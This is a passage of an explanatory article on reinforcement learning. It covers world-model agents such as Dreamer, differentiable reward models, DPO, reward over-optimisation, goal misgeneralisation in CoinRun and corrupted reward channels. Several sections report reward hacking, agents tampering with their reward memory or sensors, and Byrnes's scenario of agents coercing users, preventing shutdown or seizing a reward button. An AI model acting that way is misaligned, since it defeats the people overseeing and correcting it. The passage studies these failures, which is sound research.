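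This critic supplies the gradient, so its errors can bias the update, unlike those of a critic used only as a baseline. Suppose it was trained on pushes between 0 and 2, and the return rose steadily over that range. It may predict that the return keeps rising, even though any push above 2 sends the cart off the end of the track. The update then moves the policy towards harder pushes. If the agent is still acting in the real environment, it will soon try one and get a low return, and that result will help correct the critic. An agent learning from a fixed set of recordings gets no such correction.

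### Learning inside a model of the world

A *world model* is a network that predicts what happens next, including the reward, from the current state and action. An agent can then train on imagined episodes. Since neural networks compute every step of an imagined episode, the gradient can in principle pass from the predicted reward back to the policy.

Dreamer is a series of agents built this way. The first version, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues describe in *Dream to Control* (2019), controlled simulated bodies with continuous actions, using only images as input. It passed pathwise gradients from one imagined state to the next, which critic-based methods such as the deterministic policy gradient don't do. A learned value function estimated the rewards that came after each imagined episode, so the episodes could be short. Dreamer reached an average score of 823 on 20 tasks after 5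 million steps in the environment. The best earlier method that didn't use a world model scored 786 after 100 million steps.

DreamerV2 also played Atari games, where the actions are discrete joystick positions and button presses. Its world model represented the state with discrete variables too, so a pathwise gradient was no longer available. Hafner and colleagues compared REINFORCE with straight-through gradients passed back through the world model. They expected straight-through gradients, which are less noisy, to speed up early learning, and REINFORCE, which is unbiased, to produce better policies in the end. REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari, and backpropagating through the world model worked substantially better for continuous control, so they used a different estimator for each.

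DreamerV3 no longer trains its policy by backpropagating through the world model. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions. They wanted an agent that could learn more than 150 different tasks with the same settings, and using a single estimator for both kinds of action presumably made this easier.

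Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover Dreamer 4, says the world model was trained on 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings, then practised in episodes generated by the world model.

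Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used a method called PMPO for this practice. It makes imagined actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, but ignores the size of the advantage, so 0.01 counts as much as 50. They chose this because the agent learns many tasks with rewards on different scales, and ignoring size gives each task equal attention without rescaling the rewards. PMPO also averages the good and bad actions separately so that the larger group doesn't dominate. Like REINFORCE, it uses the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities and needs no derivative of the world model.

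So the later versions had a differentiable model of the environment but still trained the policy as if the model were a black box. The world model gave them a large supply of episodes that didn't have to take place in the real environment, which is valuable even without differentiating through them.

### When a restored gradient helps

Passing gradients through actions and the environment is most useful when the actions are continuous, the environment and reward change smoothly, and the gradient only has to go through a few steps. The benefit also has to justify the extra computation. Suh and colleagues note that a pathwise estimate takes more computation than a score-function estimate from the same number of episodes, because the software has to differentiate the simulation as well as run it.

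A coding agent meets none of these conditions. A straight-through estimator could pass gradients through its discrete tokens but not through the tests, so an engineer would have to train a network to predict the test results and differentiate that network instead.

Any learned substitute also changes what the agent is optimising. Suppose the reward for finding a diamond is exactly what the designer wants, but the world model wrongly predicts that digging at a certain angle produces one. That angle then earns a high predicted reward, so training favours it. A gradient passed through the model can lead the policy towards the error. A score-function method has to sample the error by chance first, but then reinforces it like any other success. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues noted that earlier work with learned models had commonly avoided derivatives to be more robust to model errors.

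The first three versions of Dreamer had a safeguard, because they kept returning to the real environment and retraining the world model on what happened there. A policy that had learned to dig at the wrong angle would find no diamond, and the new data would correct the model. Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings, so it didn't have this safeguard, but it did have a penalty for moving too far from the policy that imitated human players. The penalty should help keep the agent in situations like those in the recordings, where the world model's predictions are more likely to be right, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on what those players did.

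## What changes when the reward is a neural network that can be differentiated?

People often can't write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or a picture attractive, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. So engineers train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and use its score as the reward. Software can differentiate every operation in the network, so the reward model can provide a gradient, unlike a test suite or a human judge. If agents exploited their rewards because the optimiser lacked this gradient, they should exploit them less when the optimiser has it.

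### Fitting the reward model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the standard three-stage set-up for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train a language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

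The reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

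$$\ell = -\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. This loss is the picture classifier's cross-entropy with two categories, "the first is better" and "the second is better". The blog post *reward in rlhf* (2024) gives the gradient. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, each in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, here 0.31.

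Fitting a reward model is therefore ordinary supervised learning with an exact gradient. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. People chose only between the kinds of answer that the first language model wrote. The reward model will return a score for any other text too, but nobody has checked whether people would agree with it.

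### Why the language model still learns by sampling

The third stage usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the new model produces. It is 0 if the two models are identical. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, that answer contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, its reward must be 0.23 higher to offset the penalty.

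In the training loop Lambert describes, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser uses the scores to update the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) lists PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE Leave One Out as typical methods for this stage. All three use the reward model's score but not its derivative.

Most reward models are differentiable, as *∇-Reasoner* (2026) notes, but the policy's tokens are discrete. The gradient shows how the score would change if the vector for the word "good" moved slightly in a given direction. There is usually no word at the new position, so the policy can only swap "good" for another word, such as "excellent". That word's vector may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the change in score.

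### Removing the reward model

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the sampling altogether. It starts from a formula for the policy that exactly maximises the reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But we can rearrange the formula to get the reward from the policy:

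$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. As *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, DPO replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between these policy terms and fits the policy directly to people's choices:

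$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference is $0.1\times(\log 2 + \log 2) = 0.14$, and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the probabilities of two answers that already exist, and the training program can differentiate those exactly. DPO therefore trains a language model on human preferences end to end in the strict sense.

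The loss still doesn't account for answers that nobody compared. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth. The ratio of chosen to rejected rises fivefold, so the loss falls, but the probability taken from both has gone to other answers, which may be worse than either. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* points out that both answers may also be better than what the model now writes, or both worse. DPO then pushes down one of two good answers or pushes up one of two bad ones.

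DPO also needs pairs of answers, so it can't directly use a reward function such as a classifier or a set of rules.

### Image generators have an unbroken gradient

Image generators provide a cleaner test, because the optimiser can follow the gradient all the way from the score to the parameters. A diffusion model starts with random noise and uses the same network to remove some of it at each of, say, 50 steps. The common version adds no further noise, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness. An engineer can treat it as an outside input and use the pathwise estimator.

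Memory was an obstacle, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer at every step of generating an image. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this would take about a terabyte for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Training about 800,000 added LoRA parameters instead of the model's 800 million reduced this to about 500 gigabytes. Storing only some of the intermediate results, and recomputing the others when needed, reduced it further to 15 gigabytes. The paper's method, AlignProp, takes about twice as much computation per training step but needs fewer steps.

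*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method called DRaFT. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal, to raise the score its pictures received from a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's attractiveness from 1 to 10. DRaFT raised this score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did.

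Clark and colleagues got the best results for the computation used by differentiating only the last of the 50 steps. Performance fell when they differentiated through more than ten steps, because the gradients grew very large. Prabhudesai and colleagues say that stopping after one step fits the reward model too loosely, and instead backpropagate through a random number of steps between 0 and 50.

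Some of the improvement was real. Fewer than half of the pictures for "a raccoon washing dishes" matched the prompt before training, and almost all did after a large run with several rewards. Models that Clark and colleagues trained on one predictor of human preferences also did fairly well on a different one, which would be unlikely if they had only learned the first predictor's mistakes. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) concludes that such methods are clearly faster than reinforcement learning and often reach better final results.

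But both groups also saw over-optimisation. Clark and colleagues' pictures improved at first, but eventually the model produced nearly the same high-scoring picture over and over, which they call reward hacking. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through all the steps, their model drew the same picture for every prompt after only two passes through the training prompts.

An exact gradient moves the model towards the highest average score, which can mean less variety. Suppose one picture scores 8.1 and a thousand others score 8.0. A model that draws all of them equally often averages about 8.0, while one that always draws the first averages 8.1. If the score doesn't depend on the prompt, the highest-scoring policy is to draw that one picture for every prompt. The designer wanted variety but left it out of the reward.

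The remedies limited how much the model changed. Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but multiplying the trained LoRA parameters by a number below 1 worked best. This moves the model part of the way back to where it started. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the random number of steps for the same purpose. They report that people preferred AlignProp's pictures to those from reinforcement learning, though the researchers had also used human evaluations to choose how many steps to backpropagate through.

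Clark and colleagues also showed, this time on purpose, how easily following a gradient can expose a scorer's weaknesses. They gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when an image classifier labelled the result "cat". The generator learned to draw animals with the shape of a mouse but the texture of a cat, which revealed that the classifier relied too much on texture.

### Backpropagating a reward model into a language model

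For language models, *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) combined Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimator to pass an approximate gradient from the reward model through the generated tokens. The language model, Qwen3-4B, had to continue a film review in a positive tone from its first sentence or two, using up to 64 tokens. The reward model was a second copy of Qwen3-4B with a small added classifier, which Nel trained on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative. Each method had 250 training steps.

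| Method | Reward on new prompts | Noise in the gradient | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| GRADE without it | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given | 1.5 hours |

We would expect low noise from a pathwise gradient, and it is encouraging that the method works at all on a model of this size. But the comparison is weak evidence that it works better than the other methods. Nel used the same learning rate for all of them instead of tuning PPO and REINFORCE separately, and REINFORCE barely moved away from the original model. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they can't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

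The KL penalty raises another doubt. GRADE's best version had a divergence of about 10 to 12 from the original model, and $\beta$ was 0.1. If the training objective uses this same divergence, the penalty was about 1.0 to 1.2, which is more than the reward of 0.763. REINFORCE would then have done better on reward minus penalty.

Nel also measured success with the same reward model that supplied the gradient. A reward of 0.763 could mean that the reviews became more positive, or that the model found words that the classifier overrates. Nel didn't use an independent judge, which could have distinguished the two, so we can't tell from this experiment whether backpropagation leads to more or less reward hacking.

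The method also works only if the reward model uses the same vocabulary as the language model. Nel suggests keeping PPO for reward models with a different vocabulary and for rewards that need actual text.

Other recent work uses a reward model's gradient without training the language model on it. *∇-Reasoner* adjusts the tokens of a single answer at inference time, with a term that keeps the text close to what the language model would normally write. Gradients can pass from the end of the answer back to earlier tokens, which gives information about how an early step affected the final score.

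A less direct approach gets a separate reward for each token from the scoring model, then trains by sampling as usual. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does this with a judge model and a version of GRPO that gives each token its own advantage. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a model that grades reasoning steps. Adding these token rewards to GRPO improved accuracy in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and training reached GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter of the steps. This suggests that some of the benefit of using the reward model's internals is available without backpropagating through the text.

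### When the score rises and the quality falls

Over-optimisation is easiest to see by plotting two curves during training: the reward model's score and people's ratings of the answers. Human ratings are expensive to collect, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained other reward models on its choices and optimised against those. The score being optimised kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

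A small example shows how this can happen even if the reward model is almost perfect. Suppose 50% of a language model's answers are poor, 49.9% are good, and 0.1% use a trick, such as a confident tone with no content. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model gets the first two right but gives the trick a 2. Its average error on the original model's answers is only 0.002, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly notice. We can use the formula for the best policy to calculate what happens as the KL penalty gets weaker:

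| $\beta$ | Answers that use the trick | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

At first, training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. The trick is too rare to matter much, but its higher score makes its probability grow faster, and eventually most answers use it.

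Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, using a simplified setting where the reward depends on a single hidden direction in random data. A small prediction error on the original model's answers doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the exponential factor can magnify errors where the reward is high. They find a range of suitable values for $\beta$, which shrinks if the data used to fit the reward model was weighted by an imperfect proxy. A lower value improves the policy more when the reward model is accurate, but it also makes the remaining errors more harmful.

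Newer experiments also track both curves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking gets worse as the policy moves away from the answers used to train the reward model. Its method gives less influence to answers whose advantage might have the wrong sign. In its experiments, this kept the true reward from falling and raised it further.

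DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. It fits an implicit reward, defined by its policy, to a limited set of human choices, and this reward can be wrong about other answers. Higuchi and colleagues cite earlier work on over-optimisation in offline alignment, the family of methods, including DPO, that learn from fixed data.

### Does the gradient make reward hacking better or worse?

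The calculation in the table doesn't involve an optimiser. Higuchi and colleagues also assume perfect optimisation and study the resulting policy. If the reward model overrates a trick, the best policy uses it, and any method that gets close enough to that policy will use it too. This still happens in image generators trained with a full gradient. The lack of a gradient therefore can't be the basic cause of reward hacking.

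Search without any gradient has the same problem. *Best-of-N* sampling generates $N$ answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training or differentiating anything. In the example above, the best of 16 answers is a trick 1.6% of the time, but the best of 1,000 is a trick 63% of the time. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, give reward hacking as one reason to replace best-of-N with a method that follows the reward model's gradient. But they attribute the hacking to imperfect reward models, and the gradient-based method still relies on one.

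A comment on the LessWrong post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* points out that backpropagation, policy gradients and evolution strategies can all lower the same loss, so if one of them is safer, it must be because it tends to find different solutions. Evolution strategies and the straight-through estimator can both settle on a policy that isn't the best one for the given reward, so the comment goes too far when it also says that the methods have the same end point. In practice, engineers also stop training long before any method reaches its end point.

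The gradient could still affect how much hacking we see. It lets the optimiser raise the score in fewer steps, and so reach the harmful part of the curve sooner. The optimiser may also find errors that random variation is very unlikely to find, such as a precise pattern across hundreds of thousands of pixel values. However, Clark and colleagues argue that finding gaps quickly helps designers fix the reward.

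Differentiable rewards can still be hacked, but neither the image experiments nor *GRADE* can show whether using the gradient makes hacking more or less severe for a given improvement in the score. A fair test, which no one has yet run, would train the same model against the same reward model with and without the gradient, stop both runs at the same score and the same KL divergence, and ask people to judge the results.

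### A reward network that users can adjust

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a much more ambitious use of reward networks in their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes and criticises the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. The world contains many measurable quantities that could serve as rewards, such as profits, exam results and energy consumption. They accept that maximising just one of these wouldn't give us an AI that users can direct towards whatever they want, so they suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count if the user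 wants to get fitter, or use exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish.

The user would also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the network. Optimisation would then happen at two levels, with the agent maximising the network's current reward and the network changing to give rewards that lead to more satisfied users. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning. Silver has said on a podcast that if an agent made too many paperclips, people would be distressed and the system would respond by changing the reward. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed a great deal of research.

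Engineers could differentiate this network, but the gradient would still stop at the environment, because heart rates come from a person's body and exam results come from an examiner.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents, but he thinks this plan would make them dangerous because of what the reward measures. If the network rewards the steps that a fitness tracker records, a sufficiently capable agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for Spanish test results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

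He doesn't think the second level solves this. Suppose the network can put different weights on 100 measurements, and user feedback chooses the weights. If every choice of weights rewards some dangerous behaviour, choosing more cleverly doesn't help. Making the user's satisfaction the final reward leads to the same problem, because the agent could coerce or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

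The argument depends heavily on the word "every". Byrnes supports it with examples and a challenge to others to write down a reward function he can't exploit. These don't prove that no such function exists, and he thinks one probably does, since people have some kind of built-in reward system and many of them care about others. But he says nobody yet knows how to write it.

He also accepts that correcting the reward works well today. If an agent does something unwanted, engineers can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, since being switched off would interfere with whatever it is trying to do. So the disagreement is partly about whether user feedback can still change the reward when the agent has a reason to prevent it.

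In a comment on the post, one reader argued that reward hacking would also limit the agents' abilities. An agent rewarded for research papers that only look good won't become a good researcher, so companies may have to solve much of the problem before they can build very powerful agents.

Byrnes answered that companies could get useful work from an agent by waiting for results before rewarding it. For example, they could ask it to earn a billion dollars, and they would press a reward button only after the money was in the bank and they had checked how it got there. He expects this to work until the agent can seize the button. He doesn't think it would work for AI safety research, because people might press the button for a convincing but wrong argument.

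## How much about the intended objective can reward values convey?

A reward function assigns a number to every episode an agent could produce, but training uses only the numbers for the episodes it samples. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that this limits what an agent can learn about its objective, even if the designer has written the exact reward function in code. Suppose a second reward function gives the same numbers for everything the agent meets in training and different numbers elsewhere. Even an agent that was trying to do the right thing could not tell which function the designer meant.

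### Two reward functions, one agent

We can make this exact. Let $\theta_k$ be the policy's parameters after $k$ updates, $\tau_k$ the batch of episodes it then produces, and $U$ the update rule:

$$\theta_{k+1} = U\bigl(\theta_k,\ \tau_k,\ R(\tau_k)\bigr)$$

If a second run starts with the same initial parameters and random seed but uses a different reward function $R'$, its first batch of episodes is still the same, because the policy and the random draws are the same. If $R'$ returns the same rewards as $R$ for that batch, the update is also the same, and so is the next batch. If the two functions agree on every batch, both runs end with exactly the same parameters.

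This holds for REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, because all of them use the reward only through its values. A critic doesn't change anything, since it learns from the same rewards. (On real hardware, two runs with the same seed can drift apart through rounding, but the drift has nothing to do with which reward function the designer chose.)

The argument doesn't establish what the agent will do in a new situation. The agent may well do what $R$ would reward, but whether it does must depend on something other than the choice between $R$ and $R'$, such as the network's design, its starting parameters or the update rule.

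### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching the coin ends the level and earns the only reward.

Suppose $R$ gives 10 for touching the coin, and $R'$ gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end, where the coin is during training. Under either function, an agent receives 10 if it gets to the end and 0 if it hits an obstacle, so training with either function produces the same agent. If we then move the coin to the middle, an agent that runs past it to the end without touching it receives 0 from $R$ and 10 from $R'$.

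Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different objective. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

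An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

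"Run to the end" is only one description of what the agents had learned, and "go to the wall at the end" fits the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The character reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "go right" over "go to the wall".

The critic had learned something else. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned from the same rewards in the same run but diverged on a new kind of level, which shows that the rewards didn't determine which objective would be learned.

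Other games gave similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line, when later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, went to the gem 89% of the time. The designer might have meant either the colour or the shape, and the training rewards would have been the same in both cases.

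### How many unusual levels are enough?

Varying the training levels often works. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. That is surprisingly little evidence, since an agent that ignored the coin but still got it in 59% of those levels would lose less than 1% of the available reward. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to pursue it wherever it lay.

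But a few unusual levels aren't always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. Suppose 99% of training levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is best for the wrong goal on every level loses nothing on those levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops once the average return is that close, it may stop at this policy. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

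In experiments with a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced agents that ignored the cheese unless it was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to move the cheese off the dish in 1% of levels. So the 2% that worked for CoinRun isn't a general rule.

They also tested choosing levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that always heads for the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so repeatedly choosing high-regret levels makes these levels more common in training. With a 1% share of unusual levels, all the versions they tried corrected the agent's behaviour in the corner maze. The strongest version, which edited levels and knew the exact best return for each, worked in all three of their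 games with shares as low as 0.001%. When the same version had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because the agent seldom did well enough on the unusual levels to show how high the return could be.

One advantage of this method is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. But the method can only use levels that a person or program can generate, and the reward must be correct on the unusual ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice designers may get such corner cases wrong.

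### What if the agent could try everything?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity would remain with unlimited data. Someone who knew the exact return of every possible episode in an environment could recover the reward function except for two things. They couldn't detect potential-based shaping with a starting potential of zero, because this bonus cancels over the episode, and they couldn't learn the reward for anything that no episode can reach.

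Neither gap matters as long as the environment stays the same, because shaping of this kind doesn't change which policy is best and the agent never encounters the unreachable situations. So reward values can, in principle, convey everything an agent needs to know to act well in its training environment. The trouble in CoinRun arose outside that environment, in situations the agent couldn't reach during training because no training level had a coin in the middle.

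Real training covers only a small fraction of possible episodes, and people often supply rankings, which convey less than exact returns. If a person always ranks outcome A above B and B above C, we still don't know whether they would prefer B for certain or an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how close in value two outcomes are. This assumes that people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

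A trained policy retains much less than the returns it learned from, since it only needs to know which action to take. Suppose a robot chooses between three doors, and consider two reward functions:

| | Door A | Door B | Door C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $R_2$ | 5 | 4.9 | 1 |

A robot that always chooses door A acts optimally under both $R_1$ and $R_2$. But if somebody locks door A, $R_1$ favours C and $R_2$ favours B. The policy "always choose A" doesn't indicate which reward is right.

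Skalse and colleagues give the general condition for two reward functions to share the same best policies. There must be a function $\Psi$ of the state such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under $R_1$. Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $\Psi(s)$ turns out to be the best return available from $s$ under $R_2$, which is 5 in the example. Door A reaches it and the other two fall short. The condition leaves $R_2$ free to order B and C in any way.

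Even a full table of the average return after each action would leave some ambiguity about the reward function. Suppose a robot throws a ball that lands in the left or right bin with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either bin has the same average as a reward of 2 for the left bin and 0 for the right. If a wind then blows every ball into the right bin, the first function gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of what follows an action, we can choose any average reward for that action and find a reward function that produces it there while leaving the original table unchanged. Individual episode returns would distinguish the two ball-throwing reward functions, but averaging discards that information.

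### When the reward itself is wrong

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a more worrying version of the argument in reply to Hubinger. For any ordinary objective $U$, there is another objective $U'$ that matches $U$ except that it ranks one outcome above all others, in which the agent breaks into the computer's memory and sets its reward to infinity. If this never happens in a training episode, $U$ and $U'$ give the same rewards and so produce the same agent.

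In CoinRun, a designer can separate the two objectives by moving the coin. Here, no training episode can produce a reward that favours $U$ over $U'$. Rewards from episodes without tampering fit both objectives. If the agent does tamper, it receives the very high value it wrote into memory, which matches $U'$. The designer needs information that doesn't pass through the memory the agent can overwrite.

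*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a possibly corrupted version of it. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum observed reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.6 per step for baking cakes. Perhaps both readings are correct. Or perhaps the true rewards are 0 and 0.4, and a faulty sensor reports 1 minus the truth. The robot's observations are the same either way:

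| Ten steps spent | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if it reverses everything |
|---|---|---|
| In the shower | 10 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 6 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 10, and so does any mixture of the two activities, so any gain in one world means an equal loss in the other. The robot could score at most 4 points less than the best choice, which happens if it picks the wrong activity throughout. If it splits its time evenly, it scores 2 points less than the best choice in either world, and nothing can guarantee a smaller loss.

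More generally, the theorem shows that no policy can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible if any true reward and any corruption are possible. Everitt and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" result and say it isn't surprising, because with no limits on the corruption, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. Nobody thinks all sensor faults are equally likely, so the result is best read as showing that an agent needs some assumption about the errors in its observed reward.

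They also show that an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible by settling in a corrupt state, even if only a few states are corrupt and most states have a fairly high true reward. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly, because even if it knows that one or two states are misleading, it can't find out which.

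This happens because the agent can learn the reward for the shower only by standing in the shower, where the sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues propose to fix this with *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a person could evaluate a description of the robot standing in the shower while the robot is in the kitchen.

A case with two states shows why decoupled feedback helps. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts the readings taken there. If an ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) or (1, 1), with one false reading. An agent with decoupled feedback gets readings for both states from each state. If it reads (0, 1) in both, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt.

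If at most $q$ places are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by taking a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ places, or by relying on a single place known to be safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can do this for every state learns the true reward in a finite expected time, and that its average regret per step then falls to zero.

The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This is reasonable for a wet sensor, but much less so for a human judge who consistently overrates confident answers. Such a judge would give the same wrong score whichever room the agent was in, so taking a majority vote across rooms would produce that wrong score too.

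### Doesn't supervised learning have the same problem?

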